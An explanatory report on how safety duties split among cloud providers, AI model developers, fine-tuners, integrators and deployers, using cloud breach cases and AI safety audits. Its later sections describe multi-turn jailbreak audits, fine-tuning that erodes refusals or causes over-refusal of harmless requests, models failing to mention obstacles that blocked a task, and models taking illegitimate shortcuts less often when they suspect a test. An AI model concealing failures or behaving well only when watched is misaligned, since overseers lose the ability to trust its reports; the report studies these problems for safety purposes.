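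The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that Capital One had not set up effective risk assessment before it moved to the cloud in or around 2015. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank also lacked adequate controls against data loss and did not deal with alerts effectively. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and the board failed to hold managers to account over some of the concerns the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

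BigDATAwire's *Capital One Hack Highlights Poor Data Security Practices* (2019) reports that a GitHub user who had seen one of Thompson's posts alerted the bank on 17 July, almost four months after the data was copied. The bank confirmed the intrusion two days later.

AWS had warning of the general problem. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services* reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. They pointed out that Google had included mandatory protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that a researcher had given the first high-profile demonstration of the attack on AWS in 2014. They concluded that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft.

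AWS called their letter baseless. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, had already told Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He blamed the firewall's configuration and the bank's broad permissions, and said an intruder with that much access could have reached the data in other ways. AWS offered tools for spotting excessive permissions and unusual data transfers, as it pointed out to Krebs, but most of them were optional extras.

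Schmidt was right that the theft depended on the bank's mistakes. With narrower permissions, the stolen credentials would have given access to much less. The protection Google used also might not have stopped Thompson. It required an extra piece of identifying information in each request, and AWS later reported that many SSRF flaws let attackers add such information.

His letter also said AWS knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromises among its customers, but the indictment weakens his case. It alleged that Thompson had stolen data from more than 30 AWS customers, including a state agency, a university and a company that sells data protection. If so many organisations make a similar mistake, better training at one bank will not solve the problem.

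Few people had the skills involved. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, told Krebs that SSRF would not appear in "any critical configuration guide" for someone without specialised knowledge of AWS. Netflix had built its own system for detecting stolen AWS credentials. About two months before Krebs's article, Capital One had hired one of the engineers who wrote about that system.

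#### A safer version that customers had to switch on

In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to begin with a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. The program receives a secret token in return and must present it with every later request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reported that this design would block the vast majority of such attacks. The company still described the old version as "fully secure" and left both versions on by default, so a machine was protected only if its owner turned the old one off.

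In 2022, *State of AWS Security*, a report by the cloud monitoring company Datadog, found that 93% of EC2 machines did not enforce the safer version, meaning they did not accept only that version. The 2024 edition of *State of Cloud Security* found that 32% did enforce it. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that half did, with older machines lagging behind. All three figures come from Datadog's customers, who may be more careful than average.

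AWS changed the default slowly. It announced in *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) that machine types released from mid-2024 would use only the new version unless a customer turned the old one back on. AWS tells customers to change the setting themselves on machines already running or replace them, so the remedy for a 2019 theft was still incomplete in 2026.

AWS delayed because a compulsory change could break a lot of software written for the old service, as Johnson acknowledged. It left each customer to decide when to take that risk, including customers who had never heard of the metadata service.

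Capital One paid most of the public penalties. The OCC fined it $80 million in an order that does not mention AWS. According to Visbanking's *OCC Ends 2020 Capital One Consent Order*, the bank also settled a class action for $190 million, and the OCC has since lifted its order requiring improvements. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital one hacker* reports that a judge ordered the hacker, Thompson, to pay $40.7 million in restitution.

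### Snowflake and the optional second factor

Snowflake runs a service in which companies store and analyse large amounts of data. Its customers decided who could sign in and how. They could use multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, but Snowflake did not require it.

From April 2024, a criminal group signed in to Snowflake customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied their data and demanded money. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated and published its findings that June. By then, it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. The victims included Ticketmaster and AT&T. The group copied records of calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

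Mandiant traced every case it handled to passwords stolen from customers. Malware had collected them from the computers of employees or contractors, in one case as early as November 2020. Some contractors used the same laptop for work, games and pirated software, and one infected laptop could expose several clients. The accounts the thieves entered did not use multi-factor authentication. Some of the passwords still worked years after they were stolen, and the customers had not limited sign-ins to trusted networks.

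Snowflake and the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike said in a joint statement that they had found no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of Snowflake's platform had caused the thefts. Under the shared responsibility model, that is a complete defence, because customers are responsible for accounts and access in every type of service. Each victim could have changed its passwords or required a second factor.

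Snowflake and its customers had different information. A customer knew about its own users but often knew little about the state of a contractor's laptop. Snowflake ran the sign-in system for everyone, so it could count how many accounts across all its customers relied on a password alone. Mandiant found that at least 79.7% of the accounts used in the campaign had passwords that had already leaked. Anyone who compared leaked passwords with customer accounts could have warned many of the victims before the thefts.

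Snowflake responded by changing its default security settings. In July 2024 it gave administrators an option to require a second login factor for everyone in their account. That October it made the second factor the default for human users of new accounts. In December it announced that it would stop accepting passwords alone from any user by November 2025, a deadline it later extended into 2026. Existing customers, whose accounts the thieves had entered, again waited longest for the new default.

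### Microsoft's stolen key and the logs that cost extra

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the Microsoft cloud mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the US government has linked to China, took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated the breach and published its report in 2024.

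Microsoft supplied email as finished software, so it held most of the security duties, including protecting its signing keys. When someone signs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The mail system opens the mailbox to anyone with a properly signed token. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for government mailboxes, but it did because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks.

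Microsoft should also have retired the key by then. It had replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage, and it had no automatic system to take over. The Board found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. It called the intrusion preventable and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained the key.

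No customer could have prevented this intrusion, because no customer could see the key or the flaw. Customers could only watch their own accounts for odd behaviour. The State Department's security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". It went off on 15 June 2023, and the next day the department told Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion itself.

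The alert relied on a log that recorded which messages someone had opened and with which program. Microsoft included that log only in a more expensive licence, which the State Department had bought. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said at the time that they knew of no other log that would have shown the intrusion. An organisation with a cheaper licence still had to protect its accounts, but it could not have seen that someone was reading its mail.

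After pressure from CISA, Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to give customers more logs at no extra charge. By February 2024, all US federal agencies had them. Microsoft also raised the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days but still charged extra for longer storage, which customers need to trace an intruder who went unnoticed for more than six months. It also moved its signing keys into dedicated secure hardware that replaces them automatically.

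The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers treat security logs as a core part of their service, but it had no power to enforce the recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

### Settings, information and skill

In each of these cases, customers had a duty under the shared responsibility model that many were poorly equipped to perform. Capital One had to configure software whose dangers few people outside specialist teams understood. Snowflake's customers had to add a protection that the service did not require. Microsoft's customers had to watch for intruders, but many had not paid for the log that would have revealed the intrusion. The State Department, which had the log and staff who knew how to use it, detected the intrusion.

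Providers reply that customers control their own settings. AWS told Krebs that its services, when "properly configured and monitored", offered unmatched security. Providers also often cannot tell whether a setting is a mistake, because a folder that anyone can read may hold a public website or a hospital's records. If a provider overrode customers' choices, it could break working systems and would have to make decisions about data it has promised not to inspect.

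This argument is strongest when the customer has made a choice, but customers often just accept what the provider set up. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud creates AI services with long-lived access keys already in place, and 97% of organisations that use these services leave that default unchanged. Anyone who steals such a key can keep using it for a long time. On AWS, where equivalent keys are not the usual means of access, only 17% of organisations that use its Bedrock AI service have them.

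A provider can change a default without taking the decision away from the customer. Tafani-Dereeper notes that publicly readable cloud storage has caused data leaks for more than 15 years. AWS has blocked public access to new storage folders by default since April 2023, and Azure has done the same for storage accounts created after November 2023. Customers can still make storage public, but they have to change the setting themselves. The new defaults do not apply to storage created before the changes.

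Google Cloud has proposed a broader alternative called "shared fate". It argues that shared responsibility "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes", and that the provider should work with customers to secure their side too. Under this approach, Google provides secure default settings, ready-made configurations that it tests and updates, firm advice about which controls to use, and tools that check for problems afterwards. AWS moved a little in this direction after the Capital One theft. CIO Dive reported that AWS would begin scanning the internet for its customers' firewalls.

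Shared fate also includes insurance. Google's Risk Protection Program, which Google still describes as a preview, lets customers send data about their security to the insurers Munich Re and Allianz and ask for a quote. The customer would pay the premium and the insurer would pay after a breach, so shared fate does not mean that Google compensates customers for their losses.

Google lists its Policy Intelligence tools as part of shared fate, but Tafani-Dereeper notes that since January 2024 it has restricted them to organisations that use its Security Command Center. The tools can compare the permissions a program has with those it uses, the check that Capital One's firewall needed. Google has a commercial interest in presenting its cloud as safer, and its page gives no figures on whether customers under shared fate suffer fewer breaches. The record of changed defaults is better evidence for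 shared fate, because defaults reach customers who never read the advice.

### Cars and clouds compared

Carmakers and cloud providers both put the division of work in writing, but the documents differ in almost every other respect.

| | Interface agreement between carmaker and supplier | Cloud shared responsibility model |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The customer and supplier negotiate it | The provider publishes it |
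| What it covers | Particular parts for a particular vehicle | A type of service, whatever the customer does with it |
| What evidence passes between them | The supplier receives safety requirements; the customer receives results and can audit the supplier | The provider offers the same compliance documents to its customers and learns little about their use |
| How many customers it serves | Usually one | Everyone who uses the service |
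| Who bears the remaining risk | Mostly the carmaker, which answers for the finished vehicle | Mostly the customer, which answers for its data and settings |

The cloud model's great advantage is that the provider doesn't have to write a separate interface agreement with each customer. Such an agreement can take months to write, and no provider could write one for every clinic that rents a server. A published model also gives small customers the same division of duties as large ones, and regulators and auditors can learn it once. Large customers can sometimes negotiate further terms, but the basic division stays the same.

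The drawback of a generic model is that nobody examines the particular product. AWS and Capital One had no exchange about the firewall like the one between a carmaker and its radar supplier, and a customer who reads AWS's model learns that it must configure its firewall but not which configuration is dangerous. The Tempe crash shows that even two companies working closely on one vehicle can fail to notice that they have lost a safeguard. Companies that rely on a generic model may never have an occasion to check.

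In both the car and cloud industries, most of the remaining risk falls on the customer. A carmaker can refuse a part that fails its assessment, but most cloud customers can only accept the terms or go to another provider with similar ones. They also depend on the provider to change unsafe default settings, as AWS, Snowflake and Microsoft did after thefts had become public.

An integrator usually buys a foundation model on standard terms, as a cloud customer does. But its safety questions are closer to a carmaker's because they concern one assembled product, and the integrator cannot answer them from a table of duties that the developer publishes for all its customers.

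## Testing behaviour before and after a model is changed

A model developer runs its main safety tests before release, when most products that will use the model do not exist yet. The results describe one version of the model, with the instructions and tools the testers gave it. Other companies then change some of those conditions, and the developer may later replace the model itself.

Developers can test a model extensively before release. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff could use it. Testers inside and outside the company also tried to jailbreak it, or trick it into breaking its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next version, covers the model's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, its ability to speed up AI research, and whether it conceals obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task.

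These tests do not show whether a note-taking assistant copies a dose correctly, because other companies build the assistant.

### Changes that can void a result

Several companies can make a developer's test results out of date, and the company that makes a change is not always best able to test its effects.

| Change | Who makes it | Who could retest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The fine-tuner, or an integrator that uses a developer's fine-tuning service | The fine-tuner, which can compare the model before and after |
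| A new system prompt | Usually the integrator; the developer, for its own standing instructions | The integrator, on the whole product |
| Added tools or data | The integrator, or a deployer that connects its own systems | The integrator; the deployer, for connections that only it can see |
| Compression | The model host, or anyone with a downloaded copy | Whoever compressed the model, if it still has the original |
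| A new version or a different model | The developer, the host, or an integrator that switches supplier | The developer, for the model; the integrator, for the product |

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its answer, whereas a system with tools can do harm directly. For example, a developer may have shown that its model refuses to recommend a dangerous dose in conversation, but the integrator cannot infer from that result what the model will do once it can edit a prescription.

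Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or by deleting weights that seem to contribute little (pruning). There is less evidence about how compression affects safety than about how fine-tuning does, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites earlier research that found alignment to be brittle under pruning. A customer who buys access from a host may not know that the host has compressed the model.

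The clinic can also void a test without touching the software, for example by no longer having a doctor read every note.

### What fine-tuning does to safety

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on an ordinary, harmless collection of instructions and answers could weaken its refusals. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models. One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the model's weights, which training for another task can overwrite. Seth and colleagues note that this explanation is contested, because some researchers could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability.

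Those experiments show what can happen when researchers do the fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi's November 2026 audit examined models that other people had already published. It covers 14 small models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and compares 12 of them with the two originals, a Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model from Alibaba. Both originals were already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

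Han and Takahashi used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. They set aside about 60% of the prompts to develop a repair method and scored the models on the rest by majority vote of three AI judges. On the safety scale of 0 to 100, a score of 90 means the model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts, averaged over five benchmarks. Separate scores cover help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability.

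Models in the Llama group scored 4.9 points lower on safety than their original, on average. The Qwen group had no average loss and in fact scored 0.7 points higher. But the individual models varied far more than the averages suggest, as these five show:

| Model | Group | Safety, compared with the original | Willingness to answer harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | 14.2 points lower | 0.8 lower |
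| code-instruct | Llama | 3.1 lower | 12.6 higher |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | 6.2 higher | 0.5 lower |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | 13.5 lower | 9.0 lower |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | 18.5 higher | 29.7 lower |

The last model refused more harmful questions, but it also refused many more harmless ones, so a tester who asked only harmful questions would see only the improvement. An assistant with the same fault might decline to write up a consultation about an overdose. All four Qwen models became less willing to answer harmless requests, by 20.1 points on average, but the group's steady safety score does not reflect this change.

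The models in the main study have one to two billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial products. Han and Takahashi also examined two groups of five larger models. They chose well-documented models by hand, so the audit cannot show how common these losses are across Hugging Face. The averages are weak evidence that Llama models lose more than Qwen models, because there are only eight models in one group and four in the other.

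One member of the Llama group is the untuned base model from which Meta made the original, so it never had the safety training that the others might have lost. It scored 17.5 points lower than the original on safety, the largest gap in the group. Without it, the group's average loss falls to about 3.1 points. The sample also includes deliberately unsafe variants, but they do not explain the average loss. A Llama model whose maker had removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower, and a Qwen model trained on harmful data scored 2.7 points lower.

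A company that wants to reuse one of these models can't learn much from its documentation. Han and Takahashi found that neither a model's stated purpose nor the safety notes on its page could replace test scores. They also compared each model's internal representation of refusal with the original model's. Some models that were nearly identical to the original by this measure still behaved much worse, so someone has to run the model and read what it writes.

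Han and Takahashi's repair method takes a pattern associated with safe behaviour from the original model and adds it to the fine-tuned model's weights without further training. It raised the Llama group's safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost, with little effect on how they handled harmless requests. In the Qwen group, versions of the method that improved safety tended to worsen other results more. They tested the repair on prompts from the same benchmarks they had used to build it, but did not test it against attackers who adapt. Applying such a patch changes the model again, so a company that does this needs to retest it.

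### When the tests disagree

Even a fine-tuner that retests its model can get opposite results from two reputable tests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters on five harmless data sets, then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks.

The benchmarks disagreed most clearly on a Llama model with eight billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. It gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, so a developer who fine-tuned such a model could truthfully publish either result.

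The results also depend on the choice of judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one AI judge to detect harmful content and another to detect compliance with the request. A model that responds to a dangerous question with a warning and some general information may comply without doing harm. When the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, its harm rate fell between the first and last pass through the training data, while its compliance rate rose.

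The harm judge could not correctly score some models' failures. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with four billion parameters answered many safety questions with a single letter. The judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help to someone asking for dangerous instructions. The measured harm rate for the most accurate version of this model rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% after it.

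A fine-tuner that trains a model to produce only structured consultation notes could run into the same problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety, and suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the fine-tuned model expects. Standard benchmarks do not do this, so the fine-tuner has to write some of the tests itself.

In Han and Takahashi's tests, safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the training data and then improved. By the end, both larger models were about as safe as they had been at the start. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, but a company cannot assume that it has, or by how much. Using many benchmarks and three judges makes their results less dependent on the quirks of any one test, though an average over benchmarks can still hide the sort of disagreement that Vishnubhotla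 and colleagues found.

### One model in two products

Even if the weights stay the same, the product around a model can make it more or less safe. To measure this, researchers at McGill University in Canada tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in May and June 2026 through both the API that integrators use and the app that the public uses (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026, *Online Harms AI Audit*). They tested Meta AI only as an app because it had no public API.

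An AI attacker held conversations of up to 20 turns with each system, starting innocently and working towards one of ten harmful goals, such as encouraging self-harm in a child. An attack succeeded if a separate AI judge rated the harmful answer convincing and specific. Overall, 145 of 420 attacks succeeded.

| Product | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks through the app |
|---|---|---|
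| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

ChatGPT's app seems much safer than its API, but Steel and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the app's safeguards because the two ran different models. The API served GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served a smaller model and sometimes a more advanced one. They also reached the APIs through a reseller, which might have passed requests to another host. Gemini's app added essentially no protection. Meta AI's filter blocked 87% of conversations, mainly at the harmless opening message, so the app's low figure comes partly from blocking the subject altogether.

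A company that tries out ChatGPT, likes how it handles difficult requests and then buys API access may not get the safeguards it saw, because OpenAI offers its moderation filter to API customers as a separate service and does not include it by default. Steel and colleagues add that, for three of the four products in the audit, the public cannot find out which filters the provider has placed between the user and the model.

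OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, gives a more direct example of a product changing a model's behaviour. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that instructions added in Codex, its coding product, substantially reduced these omissions.

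Those instructions are part of Codex, not the model. An integrator that builds a note-taking assistant on the same model would have to write and test its own instructions. Without them, an assistant that failed to open a patient's medication list might produce a tidy note that doesn't mention the failure.

### A silent change of version

Google released a new Gemini model while Steel and colleagues were working, so they repeated all their API tests on it. They used the same goals, attacker and judge, with 60 conversations for each version.

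The overall attack success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but the rates for some topics and languages changed much more. Attacks seeking self-harm content succeeded in 10 of 12 conversations with the old version and 4 of 12 with the new one. Attacks seeking help with cyberbullying succeeded in 1 of 6 conversations with the old version and all 6 with the new one. The success rate rose from 57% to 77% in English and fell from 60% to 47% in French.

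With so few conversations in each category, chance could explain some of these changes. Steel and colleagues repeated most attacks, and in 27% of their test cases the attack worked on some attempts and failed on others. For Gemini the figure was 50%. But if even some of the changes are real, an integrator whose product serves teenagers and one whose product serves French speakers would need different warnings about the same update, which an overall score would not provide.

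### Models that suspect a test

A test can mislead developers and integrators about how a model behaves in use if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British government, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

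A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave the same way. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to find out whether such suspicion changed its behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

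In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

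When a model is aware that it is being tested, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones, because the model may have behaved well only for the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. An integrator may have an advantage over the developer here because it can test with the real template, the real tools and realistic consultations, which probably look less like a test than a list of benchmark questions does.

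### Who tests whole products

Few companies publish evidence that they have tested a complete product. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 widely used AI agents, products that can use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and nothing about tests by outsiders for 23.

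Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. Most of the other agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Their makers add tools and instructions that the model developer's tests don't cover, and none of them had published an evaluation of the resulting agent.

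Business agents had the most gaps, with no information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling business agents mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance with standards. HubSpot, for example, sells Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI models they can't inspect. HubSpot can't foresee everything these businesses will build. An outside firm tested Breeze for security weaknesses, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

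These customers can also change the product after it has been tested. Nine of the 30 agents let them choose among models from different providers. A clinic using one of these agents could replace the tested model by picking another from a menu.

The index relies on public information up to the end of 2025, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. Some companies may have tested their agents thoroughly without publishing anything, and others may have published since. However, a clinic choosing between two products can't use unpublished tests to compare them.

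### Should whoever changes it retest it?

The simplest way to divide this work is for the company that changes the model or product to retest it. That company knows when the change happened, often still has the earlier version, and can cancel the change if the results are bad. Seth and colleagues argue that the developer who fine-tuned the model is typically best placed to measure a loss of safety or repair it. Some repairs require the fine-tuning data, which other companies in the chain may never see.

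The rule should apply to small changes as well as large ones. EU law uses a computing power threshold to decide when a fine-tuner takes on a model developer's duties, but computing power poorly predicts how much behaviour will change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a common method that typically trains less than 1% of a model's parameters, which left it answering safety questions with single letters.

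Full audits are too expensive to repeat after every edit. Han and Takahashi's took thousands of prompts and three judges, and Steel and colleagues needed 60 long conversations for each system to cover ten goals. An integrator would stop improving its product if every change to a system prompt required an audit of that size. It makes more sense to run a short, fixed set of cases from the product, including conflicting doses and inaudible passages, after each edit and save the full tests for a new model or a round of fine-tuning. The short set must cover each serious kind of failure separately, because an overall score can stay level, as Gemini's did, while one category gets much worse.

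A retest also needs a baseline. Developers publish scores, but they use their own prompts, judges and settings, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how much those choices affect scores. The fine-tuner or integrator therefore has to run its own tests on the unchanged version, which is easy if it plans ahead but impossible once the developer has withdrawn that version. Steel and colleagues could compare two Gemini models only because they had already tested the first when Google released the second.

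A model may already be unsafe before it is fine-tuned. The Qwen model that answered in single letters gave harmful answers to 27% of the unsafe questions in its baseline test. A fine-tuner could truthfully report that fine-tuning had not made such a model less safe, and still deliver an unsafe model. The companies need to agree on a minimum level of safety as well as a maximum loss from fine-tuning.

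The retesting rule works worst when the change comes from upstream. A developer that updates a model can retest the model itself, as the rule requires, but not the thousands of products that use it. The integrator can test its own product but may not know that anything has changed. The duty therefore has to be split between them. The developer or host should announce the change, report which behaviours are different, and keep the old version running long enough for the integrator to test the new one. Until developers do this reliably, an integrator can repeat its short set of test cases every week and look for sudden differences. It would have to run each case several times, since the same attack on the same model can succeed once and fail the next time.

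Separate changes can also interact in the product. Suppose the fine-tuner releases an improved model in the same week that the integrator connects the assistant to the pharmacy's ordering system. Each company retests its own change and finds no fault, but the fine-tuner had no pharmacy connection to test with, and the integrator tested with the old model. Under a strict reading of the rule, both have done their duty, even though neither tested the two changes together. Whoever assembles the product should therefore test the final combination, including the parts it did not change, before the clinic receives it.

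## Monitoring products in use

Even thorough testing will miss some of the requests, accents and medical histories that a product has to handle, so somebody has to notice failures after release. Several companies usually hold parts of the evidence, and each part may look harmless by itself.

### One wrong note

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. The note-taking assistant writes "once a day", the doctor approves the note without reading it closely, and the next prescription is for a daily dose, which can be fatal.

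If the integrator buys access directly from the developer, the developer's servers receive the transcript and produce the note, so the developer's logs may contain both the transcript and the faulty note. But the developer can't tell whether the transcript comes from a real consultation or an exercise for medical students, and it doesn't learn whether the doctor corrected the note. If the integrator buys the model through a cloud host, the host may hold the logs instead, and the developer may receive nothing.

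The integrator knows which model version and system prompt produced the note, but it doesn't see what happens to the patients. If it designed the product to record corrections, it can also see doctors at several clinics changing "once a day" to "once a week".

When the patient comes back ill, the clinic is the only company in the chain that can connect the note with the harm. But it can't tell from a single case whether the assistant makes this mistake regularly, and it may reasonably suspect the doctor or the pharmacy first. The integrator is therefore best placed to find a pattern of mistakes, and the clinic is best placed to establish that they hurt people.

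OpenAI usually keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and keeps them longer only if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. The compliance logs it provides to enterprise customers also last 30 days, so customers who want a longer record have to keep downloading them. If the patient's next appointment is three months away, these logs will probably be gone before anyone asks for them, so the integrator or the clinic needs its own record.

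### What providers look for

Developers and hosts monitor the models they run mostly to catch customers who break their rules. They use classifiers, automated systems that sort text or images into categories such as ordinary conversation, weapons or child abuse. If a classifier runs before the model's answer goes out, the provider can block the exchange. A classifier can also run later on stored text, and staff may then read some of what it flags.

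A classifier of this kind would pass the methotrexate note, because a wrong dosing interval breaks no rule. Catching the error requires a check that compares each note with its transcript, and the company that builds this check has to know that the product writes medical notes. AWS suggests that its customers add their own systems for detecting problematic content, users or patterns, but leaves the decision to them.

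When a provider finds abuse, it acts against an account. On its Bedrock service, AWS may email the account holder to ask how it is using the models, and may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. The account normally belongs to the integrator, so hundreds of clinics can look like one customer. If one doctor misuses the assistant, all of the clinics could lose access. AWS also sends its questions to the integrator's address, so a clinic may never learn about them.

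### When a host sells the model

A developer that sells its model through a cloud host often gives up its view of how people use it. The terms differ by host and by model:

| How the customer gets the model | Who keeps prompts and answers | What text the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI, for up to 30 days by default | All of it |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days, but only what a classifier flags | None |
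| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | None |
| Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nobody except the customer | None |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | None |

Microsoft has run a similar arrangement. In February 2025, a Microsoft employee explained on the company's forum that Azure kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse and that OpenAI could not read them (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). The terms may have changed since.

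Two companies can also screen the same request. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google checks for images of child sexual abuse in requests to the Claude models it hosts, using a classifier separate from the safety filters Anthropic supplies with the models. If a request fails, the integrator may need to find out which company's filter blocked it.

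Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rules for Fable 5 on Bedrock have changed since its launch in June 2026, when AWS told customers that they had to opt into data sharing before they could use the model. Anthropic considered this necessary to catch new kinds of attack and jailbreak, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

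Customers objected because many had chosen Bedrock so that no developer would see their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that AWS had given up its position as a neutral party between companies and model providers. A commenter who handled health data raised a more practical problem. US health organisations need a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient data for them. The commenter's organisation had one with AWS, but it was unclear whether it could get one with Anthropic for data passing through Bedrock.

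InfoQ also reported that AWS recorded changes to the new sharing setting in a different event stream from the rest of Bedrock. A customer's security team that watched only the old stream would not have noticed a colleague agreeing to send the company's prompts to Anthropic.

AWS has since taken over the review. It keeps the text inside its own systems, where its staff may read it, and doesn't share it with Anthropic. The setting that once permitted sharing with a developer still exists, but AWS calls it legacy, and choosing it no longer sends anything outside AWS.

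This answers most of the privacy objection, since a clinic's data stays with a company it already has a contract with. But Anthropic, which knows Claude best, no longer reads the attacks that pass through Bedrock. If an attacker spreads requests over Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API, each company sees only some of them. How well the arrangement works will depend on how well AWS's reviewers can recognise a new kind of attack and describe it to Anthropic without passing on the customer's text.

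Even the customer may lack access to the stored evidence. If a customer tells Bedrock not to store a response, AWS may still keep a copy for safety review with some models, but the customer can't retrieve it. An integrator that relies on the host's logs to investigate a bad note could therefore be unable to read a copy that AWS holds.

### The Kumma teddy bear

In 2025 the US consumer group PIRG bought four toys with AI chatbots and was able to test three. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported the worst results for Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Using its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear told the researchers where in a house to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult.

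In short exchanges about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to give a little information and change the subject. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned, including teacher-student role-play. One of these conversations had started with Peppa Pig, a cartoon for small children.

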